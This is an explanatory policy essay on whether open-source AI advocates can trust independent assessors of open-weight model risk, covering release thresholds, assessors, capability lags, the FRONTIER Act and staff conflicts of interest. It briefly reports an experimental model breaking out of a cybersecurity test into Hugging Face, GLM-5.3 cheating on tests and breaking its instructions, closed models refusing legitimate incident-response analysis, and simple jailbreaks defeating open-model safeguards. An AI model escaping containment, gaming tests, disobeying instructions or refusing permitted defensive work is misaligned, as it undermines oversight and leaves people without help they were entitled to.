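# Whether open-source AI advocates can trust independent risk assessors

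## Open model releases and the bodies that assess them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, all from China, are open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

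People often call downloadable models "open source", but strictly the term requires more. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls such releases "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). These omissions matter a good deal for science but less for misuse, because the weights are all anyone needs to run or change the model.

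Open-weight models have uses that closed models cannot match. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending data out, and no supplier can alter or retire it. Open models can also help when closed ones refuse a task, as happened in the summer of 2026 after an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but turned to a Chinese open-weight model after they refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

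### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer that runs its own service can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users, fix safeguards that users have bypassed, and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. These measures all depend on requests passing through machines the developer controls, and once the weights are public, people can run the model elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. There is no "kill switch", as Hedlin (2026) puts it in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, because the developer can delete its own copy of the weights but not the others.

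The safeguards that remain after a model is published are those in its weights, mainly refusals learned in training. These are weak, because the openness that lets a company adapt a model to its own documents also lets anyone train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues call this further training, known as fine-tuning, cheap and easy, and they cite research in which users weakened a model's safety training by accident. Licences do not help much either. Meta's licence for its open models forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway.

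Recent tests suggest that attackers often don't need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so an open-source advocate may fairly want somebody else to make that comparison. UK AISI's experience with other open models is, however, consistent with the paper's results.

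### The release threshold

Some AI safety experts expect governments to ban open-weight models outright, as Hedlin notes, while some open-source advocates would accept no limits. A fair number of people on both sides could accept a compromise in which developers release models openly by default and withhold the weights only above a release threshold, a level of capability or risk that makes publication too dangerous. For example, the threshold might be the point where a model can help a novice get most of the way to making a biological weapon, or can break into well-defended networks without human help.

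Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on assessed risk, but they would have developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Under the compromise, developers can open a model by default unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

An assessor has to judge a model before its weights are published, using test results and no record of harm, because a developer can't take the weights back afterward. Withholding them also has drawbacks. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Hall interviewed, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere, and dislikes leaving the strongest systems with a few companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned Washington against "premature restrictions" in an open letter in July 2026. If the people whom restrictions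 would hurt think the assessor sides with their competitors, they will see every finding of danger as an attempt to hold them back.

GLM-5.3 had no agreed independent assessor, and it is easy to think of a reason to discount each of the four organisations that evaluated it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its Chinese developer, Z.ai, released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners it had vetted itself, so the first assessment came from the company that wanted to release the model. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an assessment on 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic, a direct American competitor, reported twelve days later that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3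 cheated its way to correct answers*, the private security company Irregular reported in October that the model had succeeded in multistage attacks and, in separate tests, had broken its instructions.

People also disagreed about what would count as dangerous. Nathan Lambert, who writes about and advocates for open models, had claimed that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked as open weights. Anthropic had restricted this closed model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. After a run of serious software vulnerabilities in October, Lambert revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stands by it, but says he is nervous about it and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly upheaval in how the industry secures its software. He and his critics mostly agree that the model can find serious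 flaws, but they disagree about how much harm follows. Test scores can't settle that disagreement unless both sides first agree on what counts as dangerous.

Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025 for when a developer should publish weights, and observed that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Hedlin adds that if the United States proposed safety rules for open models while having no comparable open models of its own, China could see the proposal as a pretext for crippling the Chinese industry.

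### Who the assessors are

An assessor here is any organization outside the developer that tests a model or judges its risks. Some are government offices and some are private.

The Department of Commerce announced CAISI in November 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It now has a third name, CAISSI, which appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much a model helps people do a task. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is probably where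 the extra letter comes from. CAISI tests models on hacking, mathematics, software engineering and scientific knowledge, and it has published assessments of several Chinese open models. Its founders gave it no power to block a release, but the Commerce Department does have such powers. Stanford HAI describes an export-control order from the department that forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline.

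In the same month of 2023, Rishi Sunak's government turned an earlier task force into UK AISI, which replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The institute tests models' abilities in chemistry and biology, hacking, and working without supervision, the areas its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers. It depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models and has no power to issue orders.

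Of these bodies, only the EU AI Office has legal power over developers. The European Commission set it up in 2024 to apply the EU AI Act to general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts, require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. The office is more a regulator than a laboratory, and ordering a provider to withdraw an open model has little effect on weights that people have already copied.

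The best-known private evaluators are small and specialised, and they have no legal power. Beth Barnes started METR in 2022 as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and it became independent the following year. It measures the length and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete on its own, and it reviews developers' claims about risk. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues founded Apollo Research in London in 2023 to test for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or deceives the people who oversee it. SecureBio, which the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt co-founded, works on biological threats and helped build a test of whether models can solve practical problems in virology laboratories.

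Newer bodies do similar work but are set up differently. Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3, is a company founded by Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo that sells security evaluations. SaferAI, a French nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos, tested the earlier GLM-5.2; The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports the results. Miles Brundage launched AVERI in January 2026 to develop standards for auditing AI companies. None of these bodies has legal authority either, although some recent US proposals would change that for private auditors by having a public body license "independent verification organizations" to check developers.

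Because they lack legal power, almost all the assessors on the list need the developer to give them access to an open model before publication, when their verdict could still change the decision to release it. After publication, anyone can test the model without permission, which is why CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic could all examine Z.ai's models, but by then it is too late to change that decision.

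### How far open models trail closed ones

The urgency depends on how long a dangerous ability remains available only through a closed developer's service. Researchers usually express this as a lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open model's score on an index of ability to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind and still the best open model, because the lag grows each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date.

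Those figures are for general ability, but hacking ability is more relevant to a release threshold. In the most careful public estimate, from July 2026, UK AISI put open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months in 2025. On 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. UK AISI also ran longer tests in which a model has to break into a simulated network step by step. One of these, a corporate network with 32 steps, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

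The headline range describes the best open model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell, when a run stalls, whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it may have overstated the lag a little. In its July assessment, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

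In October Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months. Its cyber index combines several tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the newest closed models scored 171. They warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. The two estimates don't show that the gap widened after July, because Epoch AI's method would produce a larger number anyway. It counted back from October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, whereas UK AISI counted from each open model's release.

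How far open models appear to lag also depends on the test. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so it does not show the narrowing that UK AISI saw in hacking. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, or unintentionally train on its questions.

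A lag is the time between two releases with matching scores. It doesn't measure whether either model is dangerous, and it excludes models that closed developers have built but not released, which Raschka notes could put their real lead further ahead. It does provide a rough deadline. UK AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders, and assessors have only those months to agree on a threshold and build a test for it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. At the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparably capable models were available without restrictions like those on Mythos Preview, and gave GLM-5.3 as their example. Mantell and Stewart's figures put GLM-5.3 slightly lower, at 160 against 165 for Mythos Preview. Even so, the interval is short for a public institution.

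### What open-source advocates suspect

An advocate who accepts the compromise in principle can still doubt every available assessor. Evaluators' staff may have come from closed laboratories and may expect to return to them. Their funding may come from closed developers, or from donors who had already made up their minds about open release. A government that appoints an institute's leaders can influence its findings, especially when the model comes from a rival country. The tests may show what a model can do without showing that its release lets people do anything they couldn't already do. A developer that controls what an evaluator may see and publish can influence the conclusions even if no one lies. Open-source advocates also have interests of their own, since some sell chips, hosting or models and could lose sales if a model were found dangerous.

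## Deciding what the assessor may decide

How much these suspicions matter depends on the assessor's powers. A biased laboratory that only publishes test scores does limited damage, because others can publish different scores. If it could veto releases, its bias could decide which companies survive. It makes sense to ask what a bad finding would do to a developer before looking into an assessor's staff or funding.

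### Four mandates

An assessor might, in increasing order of power, publish measurements, advise the developer, certify that the developer meets a standard, or block a release.

Publishing measurements, as CAISI and UK AISI did in their reports on Chinese open models, requires the least trust. Readers have to believe that the assessor ran the tests it describes and did not drop results it disliked, but when the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work. The choice of what to test is harder to check. Even if every published number is accurate, an assessor could mislead people by testing only some companies' models.

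An assessor that advises a developer may see much more, including unreleased models, but it decides nothing. Most of the trust has to come from the developer, which needs to know that its secrets won't reach a competitor. The public usually hears about the advice from the developer, if at all, and can't easily tell whether the developer followed it.

Certification turns a finding into a pass or a fail, so people have to trust the written standard as well as the assessor applying it. The standard is a particular worry for open developers because, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out, the customs of AI safety come mainly from closed-model companies. A standard that required developers to monitor users and ban accounts would fail nearly every open model, dangerous or not. A certificate that no law requires can still matter a great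 deal if hospitals, insurers or government buyers refuse to use models without one.

The power to block a release requires the most trust. People have to accept the assessor's measurements, its judgement about how much danger is too much, and its willingness to treat rivals alike. They will also want a way to appeal. A mistaken block is hard to discover because the weights stay private and outsiders can't repeat the test. If the assessor wrongly allows a release, the mistake may come to light, but by then nobody can take the weights back.

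An assessor can have more power than its formal mandate suggests. If a law forbade the release of any model above a certain score, the laboratory that produced the scores would in effect hold a veto, even if its official job was only to measure. Delay can have a similar effect to a veto. The best open models are only months behind closed ones, so a six-month review could make a model far less useful even if the assessor approved it.

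### What open-source advocates say they would accept

The evidence on this comes from public statements by prominent people and firms, who may not speak for the many developers who download and build on open models.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, objects to anyone having the power to decide who may build the most capable AI models. He was responding to a white paper that proposed government standards for developing such models, possibly with licences. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. The only way to be sure, he says, is to withhold the weights from the public and offer a restricted service instead. But the companies' own staff would still have the full model, and so would anyone who stole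 it. People who wanted power would then seek jobs in those companies, or in the government departments that decide who may build. He concludes that a licensing board would be undemocratic and potentially the most powerful group in the world.

Better staff, cleaner funding and sounder tests would not answer this objection, because even a perfectly honest board would hold the same power. Howard would rather regulate uses of AI, through disclosure, so that people know what they are using, and through safety checks and audits before anyone connects AI to certain kinds of sensitive infrastructure. On the scale of mandates, he would let assessors certify some uses of a model but not decide whether the model may exist.

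Rules on use only constrain people who obey them. Someone using a downloaded model to make a pathogen will not file a disclosure, and liability after an attack comes too late to prevent the harm. Howard proposes protecting the equipment an attacker would need, such as benchtop DNA printers. He thinks this would be a big job but much less invasive than restricting everyone's computers. The proposal is reasonable for biology, where an attacker needs physical materials. It is weaker for hacking, because defenders would have to protect most of the world's software.

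AI Frontiers' essay also defends open release by default, but leaves more room for assessors. Governments could, "if necessary", require developers, before releasing the most capable models, to obtain a third-party evaluation, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or UK AISI, and document a decision that takes known and foreseeable risks into account. The developer would still make that decision. Governments could restrict a general-purpose model only if evidence showed, with a minimum level of confidence, that it posed an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure could reduce.

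This is the clearest set of conditions from the open-source side, although the essay's assessment of the danger is dated. In August 2025, before Mythos Preview, it described the advantage that the best models gave bad actors as negligible. Someone who still holds the essay's principles could now reach a different verdict on a particular model.

The industry's position is vaguer. More than 200 organisations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July that warned against premature restrictions. The signatories include Hugging Face and Nathan Lambert's Interconnects AI, as well as OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models. They concede that open weights carry real risks of their own, and they want the government to invest in datasets, tools and shared evaluation frameworks so that many people can test models. They do not say who should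 judge the risks or what finding would persuade them to withhold a model.

The letter's signatories also ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but the letter doesn't specify what counts as a demonstration. The signatories could accept a release threshold if a convincing test result is enough. If it takes an actual attack, the evidence would come only after the weights were public.

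Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business, and he wrote that it had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the testing would have to be global to work, and that even China might join because it too has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

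Amodei disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. He would settle such questions by testing, but he does not say who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. Open-source advocates care a great deal whether "mandatory testing" would give the assessor a veto over a model's release or only lead to a published score.

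Giving every model the same test may still treat open and closed developers differently. If assessors measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, both kinds of developer must meet the same standard. If they measure the risk that remains after safeguards, a closed model can pass because of filters and account bans that an open developer cannot impose. There is a good argument for the second approach, because the difference in risk is real. Still, an advocate would want to know which approach the assessor would use before agreeing to an assessment.

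Lambert (2026) wrote *6 months to live for open models* two weeks before Amodei's reply, amid rumours of an executive order on open models. He predicted that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open model meaningfully stronger than GLM-5.2, and worried that a flag from the White House's new testing scheme would be enough to trigger this. He also expected any government "right to review" to move more slowly for open models, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because the companies that sell them lobby better. He thought only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, since a ban in one country would leave the files available in others. He is therefore not against all limits, but no single national assessor could meet his condition for one.

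Lambert is also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. Lambert calls this campaign regulatory capture, because Anthropic would gain if the government shut out the accused companies. Amodei's rejection of a ban answers only part of this charge, because he still asks for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and Lambert thinks such measures would in practice remove most Chinese open models from the American market.

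None of these advocates names a body whose refusal they would accept. AI Frontiers' essay comes closest, but in it CAISI and UK AISI only receive the findings.

### What the Obernolte–Trahan bill would allow

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed a much more detailed arrangement. It centers on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses and developers hire. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the proposal uses private auditors because they are more agile than a federal regulator.

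Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. An open-source advocate may not like the connection to Anthropic, but the IVO requirement would apply to companies as large as Anthropic and not to most small ones.

Accounts of the proposal differ on whether a bad finding could stop a release, largely because there have been two versions. Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, published on 4 June 2026, would have had CAISI license the auditors. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), audits would take place twice a year, and auditors would have to refer violations involving imminent catastrophic risk to federal and state attorneys general. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section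 Summary* of the draft lists fines and injunctions for breaking its rules, but no power to suspend a model. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, noted that a developer could hire an auditor and open its records, yet perhaps not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. Under that draft, a developer could probably have released a model despite a bad audit.

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Commerce, but not an IVO, stop a release.

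The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Only "very large" developers would need an IVO, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records and systems. At least every six months, it would judge whether the developer's safety framework and practices were adequate. It would send its report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommended fixes, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether that was enough.

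A developer that failed to hire an IVO, refused it access or did not file its reports could face fines of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no such fine for ignoring the recommended fixes. The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though it is unclear whether this means action by the developer or by the auditor. Unless those rules change this, an IVO with an ordinary bad finding can only give advice, which the government also reads.

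Certification is a separate job in the bill. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending would hire a third party every year to check whether they had followed their own published frameworks. This auditor would not need a licence. King compares the two jobs to grading an essay, where checking that a student answered the question is much quicker than judging whether the argument is sound.

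The bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. An IVO that found such a risk to be imminent would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also do this without a referral, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them.

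A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue one before any technical assessment was ready. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could keep renewing it with a new written finding each time. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also challenge a final order in court.

The timing is a serious weakness for open models. Publishing weights counts as deployment under the bill, since the definition covers making a model available for copying and modification. The developer would have to publish a report on its risk assessments before or at release, with no required waiting period, so officials might learn of a release when everyone else did. An order issued after that would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not a stranger who had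 already downloaded the files.

The emergency power would also apply to developers too small to need an IVO. Trahan's office described the June draft as exempting open-source developers from transparency reporting, but the July text has no exemption for openness, only size thresholds. A start-up that trained a large enough open model could face a suspension even if no licensed auditor had examined it. King points out that a company with little revenue could spend well over $10 billion without needing an IVO.

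An open-source advocate might still prefer the bill to the government's current powers. Bullock objects that when the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, it improvised with powers meant for other things and gave the company no due process, though he doesn't say the order was wrong. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The bill would not prevent them from restricting Chinese models on other grounds.

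Congress had not acted on the bill by early September 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. In August a co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session in September and wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. If the bill is not law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

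### A release decision in numbers

Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill calls this the benchmark for their assessments. An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on who applies the benchmark.

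Let p be the chance of catastrophe that a release adds to whatever chance existed anyway (its marginal risk). Let H be the cost of the catastrophe and B the benefit of the release, in the same units. The rule is to withhold the weights if

p × H > B, or equivalently p > B / H.

Suppose that H = 1,000,000 and B = 2,000. The cut-off is then 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.2%.

If the true value of p is 0.1%, the expected harm is 1,000, which is half the benefit, so the developer should release the model. An assessor who reports 0.3% raises the apparent harm to 3,000 and reverses the decision. Society avoids an expected harm of 1,000 but loses a benefit of 2,000, so it is worse off by 1,000. The opposite error leaves society worse off by the same amount. If p is really 0.3% and the assessor reports 0.1%, the developer releases the weights, and society accepts an expected harm of 3,000 for a benefit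 of 2,000.

| True p | Reported p | Harm implied by the report | Decision | Right decision | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3,000 | Withhold | Release | 1,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 1,000 | Release | Withhold | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 300 | Release | Release | 0 |
| 1% | 0.33% | 3,300 | Withhold | Withhold | 0 |

The assessor is wrong by a factor of about three in every row, but the error doesn't change the decision when the true value is far from the cut-off. An advocate doesn't need a perfect assessor for a model that is plainly harmless or dangerous. Trust matters most for the models in between, which people will also argue about most.

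The two errors cause the same loss on average, but they would look very different. Users and the developer lose the benefit every time there is a false alarm. After a false reassurance, nothing bad happens 997 times out of 1,000 and the assessor seems to have been right, but the other three times the loss is enormous.

Because catastrophes are rare, it is very hard to judge an assessor by its record. If 100 independent releases each carry a 0.3% risk of catastrophe, there is about a 74% chance that none of them causes one. If each carries a 0.1% risk, the chance is about 90%. A long period without a catastrophe is likely either way, so it would barely help anyone tell an accurate assessor from one whose estimates were three times too high or too low.

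An assessor's incentives can make one kind of error more likely. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes. The bill has no matching penalty for false alarms, so an IVO has a reason to warn too often, but it also has a reason to warn too seldom because the developer chooses it. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

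So far the example has treated H and B as known, but they depend partly on what people value. Suppose three people agree that p is 0.1%. The first puts the benefit at 2,000 and would release the model. The second cares less about competition or about independence from a few large suppliers and puts the benefit at 500, which gives a cut-off of 0.05%, so this person would withhold it. The third accepts 2,000 but insists that benefits exceed expected harm tenfold, because nobody can reverse a release. That gives a cut-off of 0.02%, so the third person would withhold it too. More testing would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on p.

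An evaluator who is good at measuring p has no special authority to choose among those cut-offs. An assessor would be easier to trust if it reported p, with its uncertainty, to a public body that had already set the acceptable level. King suggests a similar division of labour, in which CAISI supplies shared measurement methods and other officials handle licensing and enforcement. The FRONTIER Act mixes the two tasks, because each IVO would also decide whether a developer's precautions were acceptable. The Under Secretary would approve the IVO's methods, but the bill sets no figure for how much risk a given benefit can justify.

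When the risk estimate is uncertain, someone must also decide where the burden of proof lies. Suppose an honest assessor can say only that p is between 0.05% and 0.5%. The cut-off of 0.2% falls inside that range, so the measurement alone doesn't settle whether to release the weights. Under the compromise, which favours release unless somebody shows danger, the weights would be released. Under the stricter rule that Özcan and colleagues prefer, they would stay private. AI Frontiers' demand for a minimum level of confidence before any restriction puts the burden on the assessor, and an advocate who wants that should get it in writing before testing starts.

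Even an assessor that only reported p would have to use a lot of judgement, because no test measures p directly. The assessor has to calculate it by multiplying other estimates: the chance that a person attempts an attack, that the model gives them help they could not get elsewhere, that the attempt then works, and that defences fail to stop it. If an assessor overstates each of these four by 32%, the result is about three times too high, such as 0.3% instead of 0.1%. This could happen without any dishonesty, because the assessor has worked for years among people who find the same things plausible.

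## Checking the staff for ties to closed laboratories

Many people who assess model risk learned to do so at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies sell closed models and could gain if an assessor kept a strong open model off the market, so an open-source advocate can reasonably check where an assessor's staff used to work. A list of past jobs is a crude guide, though, because it doesn't distinguish between ties that would affect a person's judgement in different ways.

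### Four kinds of tie

An assessor who used to work at a closed laboratory may have friends there and be inclined to believe them, which would favour the laboratory. But people also leave jobs because they are angry or alarmed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI two months before any of his shares would have vested. Coxon was not an assessor, but an assessor with that history might well judge Anthropic more harshly than a stranger would. Past work could also affect how an assessor sees open models. An engineer who has spent years building filters and account monitoring may come to think that a model without them can't be safe.

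Shares that an evaluator still holds in a former employer have a more predictable effect. The evaluator gains from a mild verdict on that company and a severe one on its competitors, including open ones. Suppose the shares are worth $2 million, and blocking a free competitor would raise the company's value by 1%. The evaluator would gain $20,000 if a severe verdict got the competitor blocked. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest. As worded, the rule would still let someone with OpenAI shares evaluate DeepSeek, which is the case an open-source advocate would worry about.

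Evaluators who hope to work at a closed laboratory have a reason to avoid offending potential employers. People do move to such companies. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI policy but had not been an assessor, joined OpenAI in June 2026 as head of strategic futures. This tie is hard to police because nobody can disclose a job offer they haven't received, which is one reason to require a cooling-off period between evaluation work and a job at a closed laboratory.

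Staff can share beliefs about catastrophic risk without having any financial ties. METR states that humanity could lose control of AI systems much more capable than people, and Apollo Research aims to reduce or prevent the development of systems that could pose catastrophic risks. Staff who share these concerns may read an ambiguous result as a warning, whoever built the model. They may be especially cautious about open models because nobody can reverse a release. An assessor can't make staff give up these beliefs the way it can make them sell shares, and hiring only people who think catastrophe is very unlikely would replace one belief with another.

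### Burns, Christiano and Hendrycks

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still being onboarded when the department picked Chris Fall instead, but an earlier version of the article had said that Burns would leave CAISI. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

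Other outlets report that Burns was dismissed. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, citing The Hill, reports that the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, but it also counts him as a CAISI director who resigned.

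Anthropic was in a public fight with the administration at the time. Mitchell notes that the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared it a supply-chain risk. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but none of these accounts gives that as a reason for the removal. The reported objection came from the White House and concerned only Anthropic, so the case isn't evidence of what open-source advocates thought. They might have had other objections to Burns, since CAISI assesses open models that compete with Anthropic's.

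Dropping Burns did not give CAISI a permanent leader with fewer ties. Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, NIST's director and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting head. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

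An earlier dispute at the same institute was about an expected appointee's beliefs. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, who had led an OpenAI team working to make language models behave as intended. The staff reportedly feared that the institute's objectivity would be compromised by his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members give priority to preventing human extinction. Christiano had publicly estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people.

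Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, appointed Christiano head of AI safety that April anyway, and defended the institute's new leaders as the best in their fields. Christiano had also been a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, but gave up that position on joining the government. This ended the formal tie to Anthropic but did not address the staff's complaint, which was about Christiano's views on catastrophe. Raimondo's defence did not address it either, because a highly competent person can still be too ready to expect disaster.

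Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had a financial stake in a safety-testing company while the center's political arm was co-sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. Many open-source advocates opposed the bill because they feared developers would be liable for what other people did with published weights. In July 2024 Pirate Wires pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded the testing company, Gray Swan, and that it might have won business from the bill's auditing requirements. Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with theirs. Some of them did have stakes in AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's loudest opponents, had invested in Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the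 bill that September.

Giving up the shares was a good remedy for the financial conflict, since Hendrycks would no longer profit if the law created demand for Gray Swan's tests. It did not weaken critics' reasons for thinking Hendrycks was wrong about the risk.

### Where the assessors' leaders came from

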